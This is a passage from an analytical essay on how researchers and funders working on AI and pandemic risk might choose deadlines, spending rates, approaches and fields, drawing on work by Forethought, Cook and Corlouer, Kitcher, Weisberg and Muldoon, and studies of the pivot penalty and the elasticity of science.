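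Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) disputes the general claim. It compares fully automated AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. A later date gives a movement more time to grow. The effective altruism community has grown by 10% to 25% a year, and eight more years at those rates would multiply its resources two to six times. People would also understand the problem better by then.

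Forethought adds that the benefit of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one. It estimates that this future would be 30–50% more valuable if AI research is automated by 2035 than if it is automated by 2027, mainly because a very early date makes it more likely that a few people seize power. It would also be 55–90% more valuable with a 2035 date than with a 2045 date, mainly because authoritarian governments would probably have more influence by 2045. A researcher who could cut takeover risk by one percentage point with a 2035 deadline would therefore need to cut it by up to 1.5 points with a 2027 deadline to do as much good.

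Forethought thinks experienced researchers and policymakers can plausibly meet that condition, since skilled people will be scarce if the deadline is early. Funders are less likely to meet it, because nobody can usefully spend tens of billions of dollars in two years. Forethought also thinks people who want to improve the future in other ways, such as preventing coups, do the most good if AI arrives more than ten years from now, because humanity is then more likely to survive and benefit. It presents all this as a rough note, and its estimates of the value of entire futures are much harder to check than a headcount. Its distinction between researchers and funders seems more reliable, because it depends mostly on how long it takes to hire people and start projects.

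### How career stage changes the answer

Todd gave similar advice for individuals in a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, where he described three scenarios. In the first, AI companies automate AI research within a couple of years, and more general AI follows by around 2030. In the second, shortages of computing power and other obstacles delay automated research until the early 2030s. In the third, present methods stop working or become too expensive, and progress stalls for perhaps several decades.

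Todd thinks the deadline a person should prepare for depends on two things. Her ability to help rises as she gains experience, but a given amount of help has less effect as more people join. He suggests that someone who has spent ten years working her way up in government might be 10 or 100 times as useful as a new graduate. A new graduate may therefore do better to prepare for the late deadline, even though she might be too late. An established official would gain less from further preparation and can concentrate on the early one.

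The best year for the graduate to aim for is the one when her ability stops growing faster, in percentage terms, than the effect of her help declines. Todd describes this as the point where the two curves cross. A tenfold increase in ability over ten years is growth of about 26% a year. If the effect of a given amount of help falls by 15% a year, the graduate gains by preparing for a later date for as long as that growth lasts, while an official whose ability grows by 5% a year loses by waiting. The graduate must still multiply the result by the chance that the deadline falls in the year she is preparing for.

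Todd's own career shows how hard the choice is. Around 2016, 80,000 Hours told its readers that it was a good time to start working on AI. Todd continued to build the effective altruism movement because it suited his skills and because its members could change causes later. He now almost wishes he had followed the advice, since many of the people who followed it now hold senior positions. We can't tell how many others followed it and achieved little.

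In *What timelines to act on*, Delaney suggests a rule of thumb for people who don't want to do these calculations. They should act as if AI will arrive at about the 30th percentile of their forecast, the date by which they think there is a 30% chance it will have arrived. On Kokotajlo's forecast, that is about 2028 or 2029. Delaney adds that staff at leading AI companies should prepare for earlier dates and high-school students for later ones, even if they all agree on the forecast. Ord also recommended this kind of specialisation to Wiblin. Ord doesn't object to someone preparing for one date, as long as they remember that it is uncertain and others prepare for different ones.

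### How quickly a funder should spend

A funder can put off the decision by investing its money, so it must choose how much to spend each year. *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) models this choice. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people.

They imagine one funder who controls all the money for reducing AI risk and divides its spending between research and influence over AI developers. Let M be the money, R the stock of research, *x* the yearly spending on research and *y* the yearly spending on influence. If *r* is the rate at which invested money grows, then with their preferred inputs:

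yearly change in M = rM − x − y

yearly change in R = x^0.3 − 0.03R

The exponent 0.3 means research has diminishing returns, so doubling a year's spending produces only 23% more new research. The last term means 3% of existing research becomes obsolete each year. Influence follows a similar equation, but its returns diminish faster and it loses 25% a year. It also becomes more expensive as others compete for the same developers' attention.

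Research and influence together determine how prepared people are. The chance of success, Q, follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness rises. Extra preparation does little at first, then a lot, then little again. The funder chooses the spending that maximises:

U = sum over all years t of p(t) × Q(t) × e^(−0.02t)

Here p(t) is the chance that AGI arrives in year *t*. The last factor reduces the value of success by about 2% for each year of delay, to allow for other catastrophes that could make the work useless.

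Cook and Corlouer calculated the best average share of the funder's money to spend each year from 2022 to 2030. The chance of success if AGI arrives immediately is 25% in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case. For two of the hard cases, they report slightly different figures in different places, so these are shown as ranges.

| Median date for AGI | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
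| 2030 | 25% | 30% | 35% |
| 2040 | 18% | 12% | 6–8% |
| 2050 | 15% | 10% | 5–9% |

Funders were spending an estimated 3% or less at the time. Compared with spending a steady 4% a year, the best schedule raises U by about 15% in the medium case with a 2040 median, and by less than 2% in the hard case with a 2050 median.

The S-shaped curve reverses the effect of difficulty between the rows. If AGI is likely to arrive soon, a funder facing a hard problem has to spend quickly to have any chance of reaching the steep part of the curve, but with more time it can let its money grow and reach it later.

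The model's roughly 40 inputs are weak. Cook wrote that he had spent at least five minutes on each estimate, "sometimes no more". When he gave most of the inputs a range of values instead of one, the best constant spending rate was only 4–6% a year, not much more than he thought funders were already spending. If the rate could change once, the best plan was about 8% a year until 2030 and 6% afterwards. He based these figures on few simulations.

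The starting sum was also uncertain. Cook and Corlouer assumed $4 billion for AI safety, a share of about $32 billion held by donors connected to effective altruism. More than half of that $32 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, whose cryptocurrency exchange FTX went bankrupt less than three weeks after they published. In their model, halving the starting money reduces U from about 0.32 to 0.22. A much smaller starting sum also makes it better to save.

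Readers raised other problems. The model assumes that a funder can always find more projects, each only slightly worse than the last. A funder that has already supported everything that seems worthwhile could waste money by spending several times as much, or even do harm, for example by giving the movement a reputation for extravagance. The model also assumes that spending can't change when AGI arrives. One of Ord's readers thought that too few people were trying to delay AGI, which would give everyone else more time.

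Cook and Corlouer's second model is closer to the problem of allocating people. In it, the community has a stock of things that grow, such as skills, trust and trained staff, and can use them up on urgent work whose benefits fade within a few years. It should use up no more than about 3% of the stock a year at first if the median date for AGI is 2040 or 2050, but 5–10% if the median is 2030. The greatest effort comes after the most likely year for AGI, because the community is still growing quickly then. One reader found this odd enough to wonder whether it was a reason to reject the model.

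### When others control the rest of the budget

A reviewer objected that the model treats funders as one actor, when each real funder controls only part of the money and has to consider what the others will do and how they will respond to its choices. That makes it a game theory problem, which quickly becomes too complicated to solve as one adds realistic details. Cook replied that the simplification was reasonable because the funders all wanted to prevent the same catastrophe. The reviewer accepted that it might be close enough, but thought other mistakes in the model made its numbers unreliable.

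Funders who share a goal still face the difficulty if they disagree about dates. Suppose a large funder has $80 million and thinks an early deadline has a 50% chance, so it wants $50 million of their combined $100 million to go to early work. A small funder has $20 million and thinks the chance is only 20%. If the small funder puts all its money into late work, the large one spends $50 million on early work and $30 million on late work. If the small funder moves $10 million to early work, the large one moves $10 million to late work. Early work receives $50 million in either case, so the small funder's choice doesn't change the split.

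This result assumes that the large funder watches the small one closely and can move its money easily. Often it can't, because it has committed to grants lasting several years or doesn't know what others have paid for. The small funder can then make a difference, but it should consider total spending rather than divide its own money according to its forecast. If others already spend too much on early work, it should put everything into late work, even if it thinks both deserve support. The same reasoning applies to a person choosing a job.

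### Working through a decision

To apply these ideas, the biologist can first write down a probability distribution for the date when engineered pathogens become easy to make. She then estimates how much work people will have done on defences by each date, and divides the date's probability by that total to get a weight. Finally, she multiplies each weight by the useful work she could do before that date. The last two columns use the earlier example, where she can do one unit of work a year if she starts now, or two a year after four years of training.

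| Deadline | Chance | Total work by then, in person-years | Weight (chance ÷ thousands of person-years) | Units if she starts now | Units if she trains first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 20% | 5,000 | 4 | 5 | 2 |
| 15 years | 35% | 15,000 | 2.3 | 15 | 22 |
| 30 years | 45% | 60,000 | 0.75 | 30 | 52 |

Starting now scores about 78 and training first scores about 98, so she should train first. If she had used only the probabilities and ignored how much work others will do, training first would have looked 59% better instead of 27%.

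She should then change the inputs she trusts least. If she raises the chance of the five-year deadline to 50% and lowers the others to 30% and 20%, starting now comes out ahead, 90 to 81. Because the result depends so much on her forecast, she may want to ask a few people who disagree with it before committing four years. She could also look for a job that trains her while she works. If it let her do half a unit of work a year during the four years and two a year afterwards, she would have 4 units by the early deadline instead of 2, and would do better than with either of the other options under both forecasts.

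## Dividing people among problems and approaches

Even if everyone working on a risk agreed on its deadline and the best way to reduce it, they should not all take that approach. When several hundred people already develop vaccines, a biologist may contribute more by joining the handful trying something less likely to succeed. Advisers and funders therefore have to consider how the whole group divides among approaches and risks.

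### Backing the less promising approach

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, argued that a scientific community can do badly even if each member reasons well. He imagined that chemists in 1787 gave the old phlogiston theory of burning a 51% chance of being true and Lavoisier's new chemistry 49%, until one experiment reversed the figures. If every chemist always worked on the more probable theory, they would all switch theories that day, although each probability had changed by only two percentage points. Anyone directing the chemists would have wanted some of them working on each theory throughout.

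A field can benefit when a minority of researchers keeps working on an idea that most reject. In the 1920s and 1930s, geophysicists seemed to have shown that no force could move the continents. A few geologists, notably Alexander du Toit, kept developing the theory of continental drift anyway, and scientists later accepted that continents move. Kitcher argues that it can make sense to work on an idea you think is probably wrong if you care more about what the community eventually finds out than about being right yourself.

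Suppose nine researchers are looking for a way to detect unknown pathogens. They have two approaches, of which at most one can work. If *n* people work on an approach, its chance of success is:

first approach: 0.6(1 − 0.5ⁿ)

second approach: 0.3(1 − 0.5ⁿ)

With unlimited staff, the first approach would have a 60% chance of working and the second a 30% chance. Each person added to an approach closes half of the remaining gap to its maximum, so the first has a 30% chance with one person, 45% with two and 52.5% with three. Since the two approaches can't both work, the group's chance of success is the sum of their chances.

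| People on first approach | People on second approach | Group's chance of success | Each person's share, first approach | Each person's share, second approach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 59.9% | 6.7% | – |
| 8 | 1 | 74.8% | 7.5% | 15.0% |
| 7 | 2 | 82.0% | 8.5% | 11.3% |
| 6 | 3 | 85.3% | 9.8% | 8.8% |
| 5 | 4 | 86.3% | 11.6% | 7.0% |

If all nine people choose the better approach, the group has about a 60% chance of success. The ninth person adds only about 0.1 percentage points, but would add 15 points by starting on the other approach. The best split is five to four, which raises the chance to 86%.

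Kitcher writes the chance of success as p(1 − e^(−kn)), where *p* is the chance with unlimited staff and *k* measures how quickly an approach responds to extra people. If N people are available, the best number to put on the better approach is:

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

In the example, *k* is ln 2, or about 0.69, and the formula gives five. The best split is more even when the group is large, when each extra person closes much of the remaining gap, or when the two approaches are about equally promising. If each extra person closed only a tenth of the gap, the best split would be eight to one. If the second approach had at most a 0.2% chance, all nine people should work on the first.

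The gain also depends on assuming that only one approach can work. If the two were independent and could both succeed, a five-to-four split would give 70%. That is still better than 60%, but some of the effort would go into solving the same problem twice.

### How the pursuit of credit divides people

Now suppose the nine researchers are selfish and want a prize that goes to whoever solves the problem. Kitcher assumes that everyone working on the successful approach is equally likely to win it, and the last two columns of the table show each person's chance. When all nine are on the first approach, each has a 6.7% chance of the prize, and the first to switch to the second would have 15%. Three people switch, one after another. At six to three, nobody else has a reason to move, because someone leaving the first approach would go from 9.8% to 7.0%, and someone leaving the second would go from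 8.8% to 8.5%. Although nobody was trying to help the group, it now has an 85% chance of success, only one percentage point below the best possible.

Michael Strevens argues in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003) that science already has a prize of this kind. Under the priority rule, the first person to make a discovery gets the credit, and others get little or none, however close they were. He explains the rule as a way to spread researchers across projects to society's greatest benefit. It works especially well when a second success adds little, as with discovering the structure of DNA. If runners-up also got generous credit, more people would join projects that others were about to finish.

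Credit doesn't always work this well. In *Herding and the quest for credit*, Strevens (2013) examined how the priority rule might fail to steer scientists properly. A 2016 talk, *The Credit Economy and the Economic Rationality of Science*, tested such claims in an economic model and also reached mixed conclusions.

Kitcher's own paper describes one failure, in a version of the model where an approach achieves little until enough people have joined. Suppose all 100 researchers are on the first approach, and each approach needs 30 people to reach its full chance of success, which is 60% for the first and 30% for the second. A researcher who moves to the second approach alone has about a 0.1% chance of winning the prize, compared with 0.6% if she stays, so nobody moves. If 15 move together, each has a 1% chance, and the chance that one of the approaches succeeds rises from 60% to 75%. Kitcher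 therefore thought it could help if laboratory heads took their students with them when they changed direction. A funder could achieve the same effect by paying for a whole team at once.

### When nobody can confirm a discovery for decades

These models assume that people can recognise a correct answer. Chemists can check a proposed molecular structure. But if a researcher claims to have lowered the chance of an engineered pandemic in 2050, her colleagues can't check, so they give credit for what they can see, such as publications, appointments and the approval of senior people.

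Credit of this kind may not spread people across approaches. In the prize example, researchers leave the crowded approach because each newcomer reduces everyone else's chance of winning. If colleagues instead reward people for working on whatever looks most promising, crowding doesn't reduce anyone's reward. If each person on the first approach receives six units of praise and each person on the second receives three, all nine will choose the first, and the group's chance of success will fall back to 60%.

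Credit also gives people little reason to check each other's work. *Novelty versus Replicability* (2017) argues that the case for the priority rule depends on findings being replicable, but the rule discourages people from trying to replicate them. A mistake about how to contain an engineered pathogen might go unnoticed until somebody released one, so a funder may need to pay for replication directly.

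Intermediate goals can replace some of the missing feedback. For example, a prize for detecting pathogens earliest in wastewater could spread people across several sensor designs. It couldn't help them choose between working on sensors and working on a treaty, because the two have no common measure of success.

Personal conviction can also preserve a variety of approaches without any prize. Kitcher thought that perseverance, loyalty and personal investment in an idea might keep people on approaches that others had abandoned. But there is no reason to expect the number of people who stubbornly stick with an idea to match its merits.

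A funder can also reserve some posts for the less popular approach. It won't know the true chances of success, but splitting people between approaches reduces the harm from misjudging them. If the funder has the two approaches in the example the wrong way round, and the second really has the 60% chance, a five-to-four split still gives an 85% chance of success, compared with 30% if all nine people work on the supposed favourite.

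### Followers and mavericks

In Kitcher's model, researchers already know which approaches exist. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates researchers who have to discover the good ones. The simulation uses a grid of 10,201 squares, each representing one approach to the same topic. Most of the squares are worthless, but the valuable ones form two hills, with the best approaches at the top.

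Each simulated researcher followed one of three rules. "Followers" moved towards valuable squares that others had already explored, "mavericks" looked for unexplored squares, and "controls" ignored everyone else. Ten mavericks found both hilltops in 99% of runs and took about 80 steps on average. Ten controls found both in 95% of runs but took about 6,000 steps, and ten followers never found both.

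Weisberg and Muldoon then mixed the types. Adding ten mavericks to a group of 400 followers raised the share of valuable squares explored from 17% to 28%. Adding ten to a group of 100 followers produced a smaller gain, from 7% to 15%. They concluded that the mavericks were leading followers to better places as well as exploring for themselves. They suggested that the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks, since a maverick can't borrow as many techniques or as much equipment from colleagues.

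In *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) inspected the code and found that errors had produced much of this result. The program used "greater than or equal to" where it should have used "greater than", so a follower on worthless ground took one step, stepped back, and repeated this forever. Another error made controls on worthless ground stand still 98% of the time. Simulated researchers who wandered at random until they reached a hill, then climbed it, found both tops in about 250 steps.

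After Alexander and colleagues corrected the follower rule, 100 followers explored 23% of the valuable squares by themselves and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The mixed group explored more in total, but only because of the squares the mavericks explored. This criticism doesn't affect Kitcher's argument that it is useful for people to work on different things, but the simulation doesn't show that they should use different rules to choose what to work on.

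Later models give conflicting results on the second point. Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, attributed the original result to implausible assumptions and built a model in which explorers and followers help each other, with one restriction. *Epistemic Landscapes Reloaded* (2018) reproduced the original results in another programming language but found that small changes to the rules had important effects. In the simulations in *Better than Best*, groups did better when their members copied any neighbour with a better solution, rather than the neighbour with the best one, because the group tried more solutions before settling. These models don't give funders a reliable ratio of mavericks to followers, but they are some reason to worry if every new group copies the most successful one.

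### Spreading money across worldviews

Funders also divide money between causes whose supporters disagree about what matters. In 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) described its policy of *worldview diversification*, which meant putting substantial resources behind each worldview it found plausible. It defined a worldview as a set of debatable beliefs about ethics and evidence that favours a certain kind of giving. One worldview gives great weight to future generations and favours work on existential risk, another concentrates on people alive today, and a third gives much more weight to animals.

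Part of its reasoning was that returns diminish, so a very large funder may achieve more by taking the best opportunities in several areas than by exhausting one. It also argued that sharing the money was fair, because supporters of each worldview might agree to it if they had to choose a policy before knowing which of them would have the best opportunities. Its practical reasons were that a funder with staff and experience in several areas can change its priorities more easily and can be useful to donors who don't share its values.

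Someone who only wants to maximise expected good will object that the funder should concentrate on whatever does the most good per dollar. Dickens (2016) argues that large foundations should choose a few causes, because returns in the best ones probably don't diminish fast enough to justify spreading money more widely. Dickens finds the other reasons for diversifying either unpersuasive or better addressed in other ways.

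The disagreement depends on how much is at stake under each worldview. Suppose a funder has $100 million, gives 60% credence to a worldview that favours preventing extinction and 40% to one that favours helping people now, and expects logarithmic returns in both areas. If success is equally valuable under either worldview, the best split is $60 million and $40 million. If success under the first is worth 100 times as much, the best split is $99.3 million and $0.7 million. In the second case, diminishing returns alone can't justify large grants to both, so the funder would also have to rely on fairness or practical considerations, or deny that the two worldviews can be compared in the same units.

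A funder that picks the highest of many uncertain estimates will tend to pick one that is too high, a problem known as the optimiser's curse. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the highest is still the best choice, so the curse alone is no reason to spread money across causes. But some estimates are much less certain than others, and adjusting for this can change which cause ranks highest. Suppose a typical cause does 2 units of good per dollar. A speculative cause has an estimate of 10, which should get 20% weight, and a well-studied cause has an estimate of 6, which should get 80%, with the remaining weight in each case going to the average of 2. The adjusted estimates are 3.6 for the speculative cause and 5.2 for the well-studied one.

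A funder known to give everything to the option with the highest estimated value encourages applicants to exaggerate. Spreading money across several good options limits how much it can lose to any one inflated claim. But a speculative cause may deserve some extra research because its estimate is so uncertain, since finding out that it really is highly valuable could redirect a lot of money.

### Who should take which post

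So far we have assumed that all researchers are equally good at everything. Now suppose that two people, A and B, could each work in AI policy or biosecurity and would produce the following amounts of good.

| Person | AI policy | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 |
| B | 6 | 2 |

A is better than B in both fields, and A's own best field is AI policy. But if each field needs exactly one person, A should take biosecurity and B should take AI policy. Their combined output is then 8 + 6 = 14 units, compared with 10 + 2 = 12 if they swap. A gives up 2 units by working in biosecurity instead of AI policy, whereas B would give up 4. Economists say that A has a *comparative advantage* in biosecurity, meaning that A gives up less than B by working there.

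This conclusion assumes that each field needs one person. If both can work in AI policy without making each other less effective, the total is 16, and A should stay there. But if diminishing returns mean that B achieves less than two thirds as much alongside A as alone, the total falls below 14, and A should again move to biosecurity.

The best assignment also depends on who else is available. Suppose a third person, with no interest in existential risk as such, would produce 7 in the biosecurity post. A can then take the AI policy post, for a total of 17, and B can do something else. If A had compared only with B, A would have wrongly chosen biosecurity. People in the effective altruism community tend to make this mistake by comparing themselves only with their friends, who often have similar skills. Someone who is the worst of five friends at starting organisations may still be one of the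 best in the community.

The same reasoning explains why capable researchers are sometimes advised to do other work. Someone who is as good at research as her colleagues might still do more good in operations, the work of running an organisation, if few of them can or will do it. She may also be more useful starting a risky project if she can cope with long hours and probable failure, because few people can.

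### Trading places across causes

Some people are best suited to a cause they don't consider the most important. For example, a machine-learning researcher might think pandemics matter most, and a virologist might think AI does. Each might do 4 units of good in the cause she prefers and 9 in the other.

| Choice | Good done on pandemics | Good done on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Both follow their own priorities | 4 | 4 |
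| Both follow their skills | 9 | 9 |
| Only the machine-learning researcher follows her skills | 0 | 13 |
| Only the virologist follows her skills | 13 | 0 |

A member of the effective altruism community proposed that two people trade places when each is better suited to the cause the other prioritizes. If one woman prioritizes pandemics and the other AI, and both follow their skills instead, each cause receives 9 units rather than 4. Each woman gets more of what she cares about without changing her mind about which cause matters more.

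The trade requires trust, because each woman would do better by her own values if only the other moved. The machine-learning researcher would most like the virologist to move while she herself stays, because that produces 13 units of pandemic work. If she moves first and the virologist backs out, nobody works on pandemics. Careers last decades, and neither can hold the other to a promise for that long.

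They also have to be honest about their abilities and plans. If the virologist was going to stay in virology anyway, the researcher should have worked on pandemics alongside her, for a total of 13 units. By agreeing to the trade, the researcher gets only 9. Someone could also exaggerate how much she would achieve in her preferred cause to make leaving it look like a bigger concession. Money is easier to trade this way because a donor can show a receipt.

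Because direct swaps would rarely be practical, the proposal suggested two alternatives. A donor could compensate for a move by giving money to the cause the person is leaving. For example, if a donor who cares most about AI pays for 4 units of pandemic work, the machine-learning researcher can move to AI without reducing the total work on pandemics. Alternatively, the community could make such moves normal by praising people who work outside their preferred cause and encouraging them to talk about it, so that others expect the favour to be returned.

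One objection is that people won't work hard for a cause they consider second best. The proposal's reply was that many members have already changed causes at least once, so their motivation can't be completely fixed. Those changes show that people can become enthusiastic about a new cause once persuaded that it matters more, but they are weaker evidence that people would stay enthusiastic about one they still rank lower. Some may also choose a cause partly to show loyalty to the group around it, and they would lose friends and standing by making a trade.

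The gains from trade may be small because people's skills usually match their priorities, which would leave few pairs with anything to trade. People who worry about AI often study machine learning, and people who study machine learning hear more about AI's risks.

### Doubts about comparative advantage as a personal rule

Comparative advantage describes the best arrangement of a whole group, but one person can't always use it to decide what to do. In a market, wages gradually push people towards the work where they are relatively most productive. Pay does this much less well in charities and research groups, so people there have to estimate their comparative advantage themselves.

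One way to choose a role is to treat everyone else's position as fixed and look for the gap where you would add most. If B already holds the AI policy post, A would add 8 units by taking biosecurity and only 4 by replacing B, so A chooses correctly. But if B already works in biosecurity, A will take the AI policy post and the total will be 12. Neither can then raise the total by moving alone, although swapping roles would raise it to 14.

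The other way is to choose first and predict how everyone else would adjust to your choice. This would lead A to biosecurity in both cases, as long as B responds as expected. The method is reasonable in a team of five people who talk to each other, but hardly anyone could apply it to a field of several thousand. A cruder rule is to list what you are unusually good at and see which of those skills employers are short of.

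Those shortages change. At different times, members of the effective altruism community have thought it most lacked web developers, AI strategy researchers or operations staff. Suppose someone adds one more unit of value a year in operations than in research while operations staff are scarce, but three fewer than in research once better candidates arrive. If she can't easily go back to research, operations is the better choice over twelve years only if the shortage lasts more than nine. Someone with broad skills who can move between roles risks less by filling the most urgent gap.

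One suggested remedy is for people to compare themselves with the whole world instead of the present community, since future recruits will come from outside it. This puts more weight on *personal fit*, how well a particular person would do in a particular role. Fit has to be combined with the value of work on each problem, because if fit alone settled the choice, there would be no point in recommending one problem over another. If the biologist thinks a unit of work in AI policy is worth 1.5 times as much as one in pathogen monitoring, but expects to do twice as much in monitoring, she should choose monitoring. She can improve the second estimate by asking employers in both fields how she compares with the people they could otherwise hire, and whether they expect better applicants in a few years.

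## What it costs a researcher to change field

How well a person would do in a new role also depends on how much of her expertise she leaves behind. The biologist has spent years learning which experiments tend to fail, which virology papers to trust and whom to ask for help, and much of that would be little use in AI policy. A *switching cost* is what a trained person loses, or somebody must pay, when she changes field. Two large studies of scientists give some idea of its size.

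### The pivot penalty

*The Pivot Penalty in Research* (Hill, Yin and colleagues, 2025) examines whether work has less impact the further it is from its author's earlier work. It covers 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015 and 1.72 million American patents from 1980 to 2015.

To measure that distance, they compared the journals a paper cites with the journals its author's papers cited in the previous three years. Let *a* list how often each journal appears in the new paper's references, and let *b* do the same for the earlier papers. Then:

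pivot size = 1 − (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

The fraction is the cosine similarity of the two lists. It is 1 if they contain the same journals in the same proportions, and 0 if they have none in common. Pivot size is 1 minus this fraction. Suppose the biologist's recent papers cite one virology journal 30 times and one genetics journal 10 times. If her next paper cites the virology journal 10 times and a water engineering journal 10 times, its pivot size is 0.33. If she writes about AI policy and cites neither of the old journals, the pivot size is 1. For papers with several authors, Hill and colleagues averaged the authors' pivots. For patents, they used technology codes instead of journals.

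A paper counted as a hit if it was among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Papers with the smallest pivots were hits 7.4% of the time, and papers with the largest pivots only 2.2% of the time. Average citations also fell, from about 30% above the norm for the field and year for the smallest pivots to about 55% below it for the largest. The penalty appears in patents as well as in 93.5% of the 153 research fields that could be tested, and in most of those fields it has grown over the decades.

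A database that merged two people with the same name would create false pivots, so Hill and colleagues took ten authors with very large pivots and checked 158 of their papers by hand. They confirmed the authorship of 96% of the papers, including all ten with the very large pivots.

Part of the gap exists because researchers who make large pivots differ from those who don't. When Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers only with their other papers, the penalty was smaller but did not disappear.

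The hit rates also leave out unpublished papers. Among 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018, nearly all of those with the smallest pivots were published as articles within five years, but the publication rate for those with the largest pivots was about 35% lower. Counting the unpublished papers as misses lowers the hit rate for the largest pivots from 2.2% to about 1.4%.

### Moves that researchers had not planned

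Researchers may change direction because their work is already going badly, in which case their later papers might have done poorly anyway. Hill and colleagues therefore studied retractions, which make a line of research less attractive through no fault of the people who relied on it. They started with 13,455 retracted papers and found 18,505 researchers who had cited one of them at least twice before the retraction but had not written it. They compared these researchers with others who had similar publication records and had cited different papers from the same journal and year.

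After the retractions, the affected researchers made larger pivots than the comparison group, and their hit rate fell. This is better evidence of a causal effect than the raw hit rates, although a retraction can harm a researcher in other ways. If her next project depended on the retracted result, she might have produced weaker work even without changing direction. Researchers who lose their topic unexpectedly may also choose the next one less carefully than those who have planned a move for a year.

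COVID-19 drew researchers towards a new subject instead of pushing them away from an old one. Hill and colleagues found about 95,500 papers from 2020 that mentioned it in the title or abstract. These papers were too recent to have many citations, so Hill and colleagues judged each one by how often its journal had published highly cited work. Even with demand for COVID-19 research so high, researchers whose earlier work was further from the subject tended to publish in less prominent journals. This penalty remained substantial after adjusting for the authors' age and earlier impact, the size of the team, the number of new collaborators and whether the paper had funding.

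### Missing knowledge or missing reputation

A newcomer may write worse papers because she lacks expertise, or equally good papers that attract less attention because nobody in the field knows her. The difference matters to someone trying to reduce a risk, because a new method for detecting pathogens works just as well if its inventor is unknown, provided the right health agency hears of it.

To examine reputation, Hill and colleagues compared papers that the same author published in the same year and field, or even in the same journal. These papers have roughly the same audience, and their author has the same general standing. The author may still be much better known for one topic than another, so the comparison can't fully separate reputation from expertise.

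Patents far from an inventor's earlier work have a lower market value, judging by the change in the owner's share price on the day of issue. Investors have little reason to care whether specialists have heard of the inventor, so reputation is unlikely to explain the whole penalty for changing field.

The papers also suggest a lack of expertise. Large pivots tend to cite unusual combinations of journals, which makes them novel, but they contain few of the conventional combinations that most hits also have. A newcomer may not know which established results her new idea should build on. This explains only part of the penalty, which remained substantial when Hill and colleagues accounted for novelty and conventionality. They did not establish how much of the rest comes from weaker skills, fewer contacts or less time. Many large pivots may be side projects, which get less effort than a researcher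 would give to a new career.

The cause of the pivot penalty affects what a funder should do. Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that a *Nature* editorial argued that institutions should encourage and celebrate the willingness to explore new fields. That would help if good work by newcomers goes unrewarded, but if newcomers mostly lack knowledge, better rewards would persuade more people to move without improving their work.

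The Unjournal, which organises public evaluations of research, commissioned a review of the working paper *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2021). Only one evaluator reviewed the paper (Kao and Reinstein, *Evaluation Summary and Metrics*, 2025). *Evaluation 1 of “Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology”* (2025) praises the data and the breadth of the method but raises four concerns: the benefits of pivoting get too little attention, the timing of rewards might explain some of the penalty, journals' preferences change, and fields might be a better unit than journals.

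The supplement to the *Nature* version answers two of these concerns reasonably well. The penalty is similar whether Hill and colleagues count citations over two, five or ten years, so slow recognition probably isn't the main cause. It also remains when they classify work by 154 fields instead of 40,225 journals. The concern about benefits is harder to answer. Someone who brings a method from physics into biology may write a little-cited first paper that ten biologists then improve on, and most of the benefit will appear in their records instead of hers.

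### How much money it takes to change a scientist's topic

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) examines how much money scientists require before they will change topic. It uses data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest single funder of biomedical research. Scientists usually propose their own topics to the NIH, but it also issues targeted calls, each with roughly $2–3 million for a narrow subject such as brain tumours in children.

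Myers paired scientists with these calls, which gave about 20.2 million pairs, and checked which scientists had applied. Only about one pair in 1,800 led to an application. He measured how close each call was to a scientist's earlier publications with an algorithm that rates how related two biomedical texts are:

similarity of texts a and b = sum over all topics j of w(j, a) × w(j, b)

The weight w(j, a) is large if text *a* mentions topic *j* often and few other texts mention it. Two abstracts that repeatedly mention the Zika virus therefore score much higher than two that mention mice.

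Larger grant budgets attracted more applicants, but the similarity between a grant's topic and a scientist's existing work mattered far more, according to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020). Being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on applications of being at the 80th percentile.

Myers used these choices to infer how much extra funding would make up for a less familiar topic. The online appendix to *The Elasticity of Science* reports that researchers would need a fourfold increase in expected NIH funding to move to a topic one standard deviation less familiar. Even a move that an outsider would hardly call a change of field can be this large. By this estimate, a virologist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys would need four times the expected funding to test a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV next, instead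 of one against dengue.

The 2018 draft, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated the extra cost at $1 million a year. The published abstract gives no dollar figure, but the draft's estimate is consistent with the appendix, where first-year awards average about $400,000, so quadrupling one would add $1.2 million. For a larger move, *Scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) estimated that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change her work by 30%, which is more than any common NIH grant provides.

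These sums include everything that makes a scientist reluctant to move, such as new equipment, unfamiliar literature, personal taste and ties to colleagues, so they are not estimates of lost output. They also depend on the alternatives. A scientist who ignores a targeted call can still apply to the NIH with her own idea, and she can't take a research grant home as salary. A junior researcher whose contract is about to end might move for much less.

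Myers also estimated the effects of the targeted grants by comparing applicants whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and on topics closer to the call for proposals, but both effects faded after four to five years. A funder that wants someone to stay in a new field may therefore have to support them beyond one grant.

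The published paper concludes that targeted calls attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the calls' extra cost. The draft concluded only that the costs and benefits of directed and undirected research were quite similar. Before applying, applicants to both kinds of competition had published an average of about 17 papers as first or last author. Afterwards, applicants to targeted calls published an average of 10.3 and the others 9.0. These unadjusted averages include people who didn't win, so they don't isolate the effect of a grant. Since similarity to the topic matters so much, the NIH may also be getting good value mainly from people who already worked close to it.

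### A break-even rule

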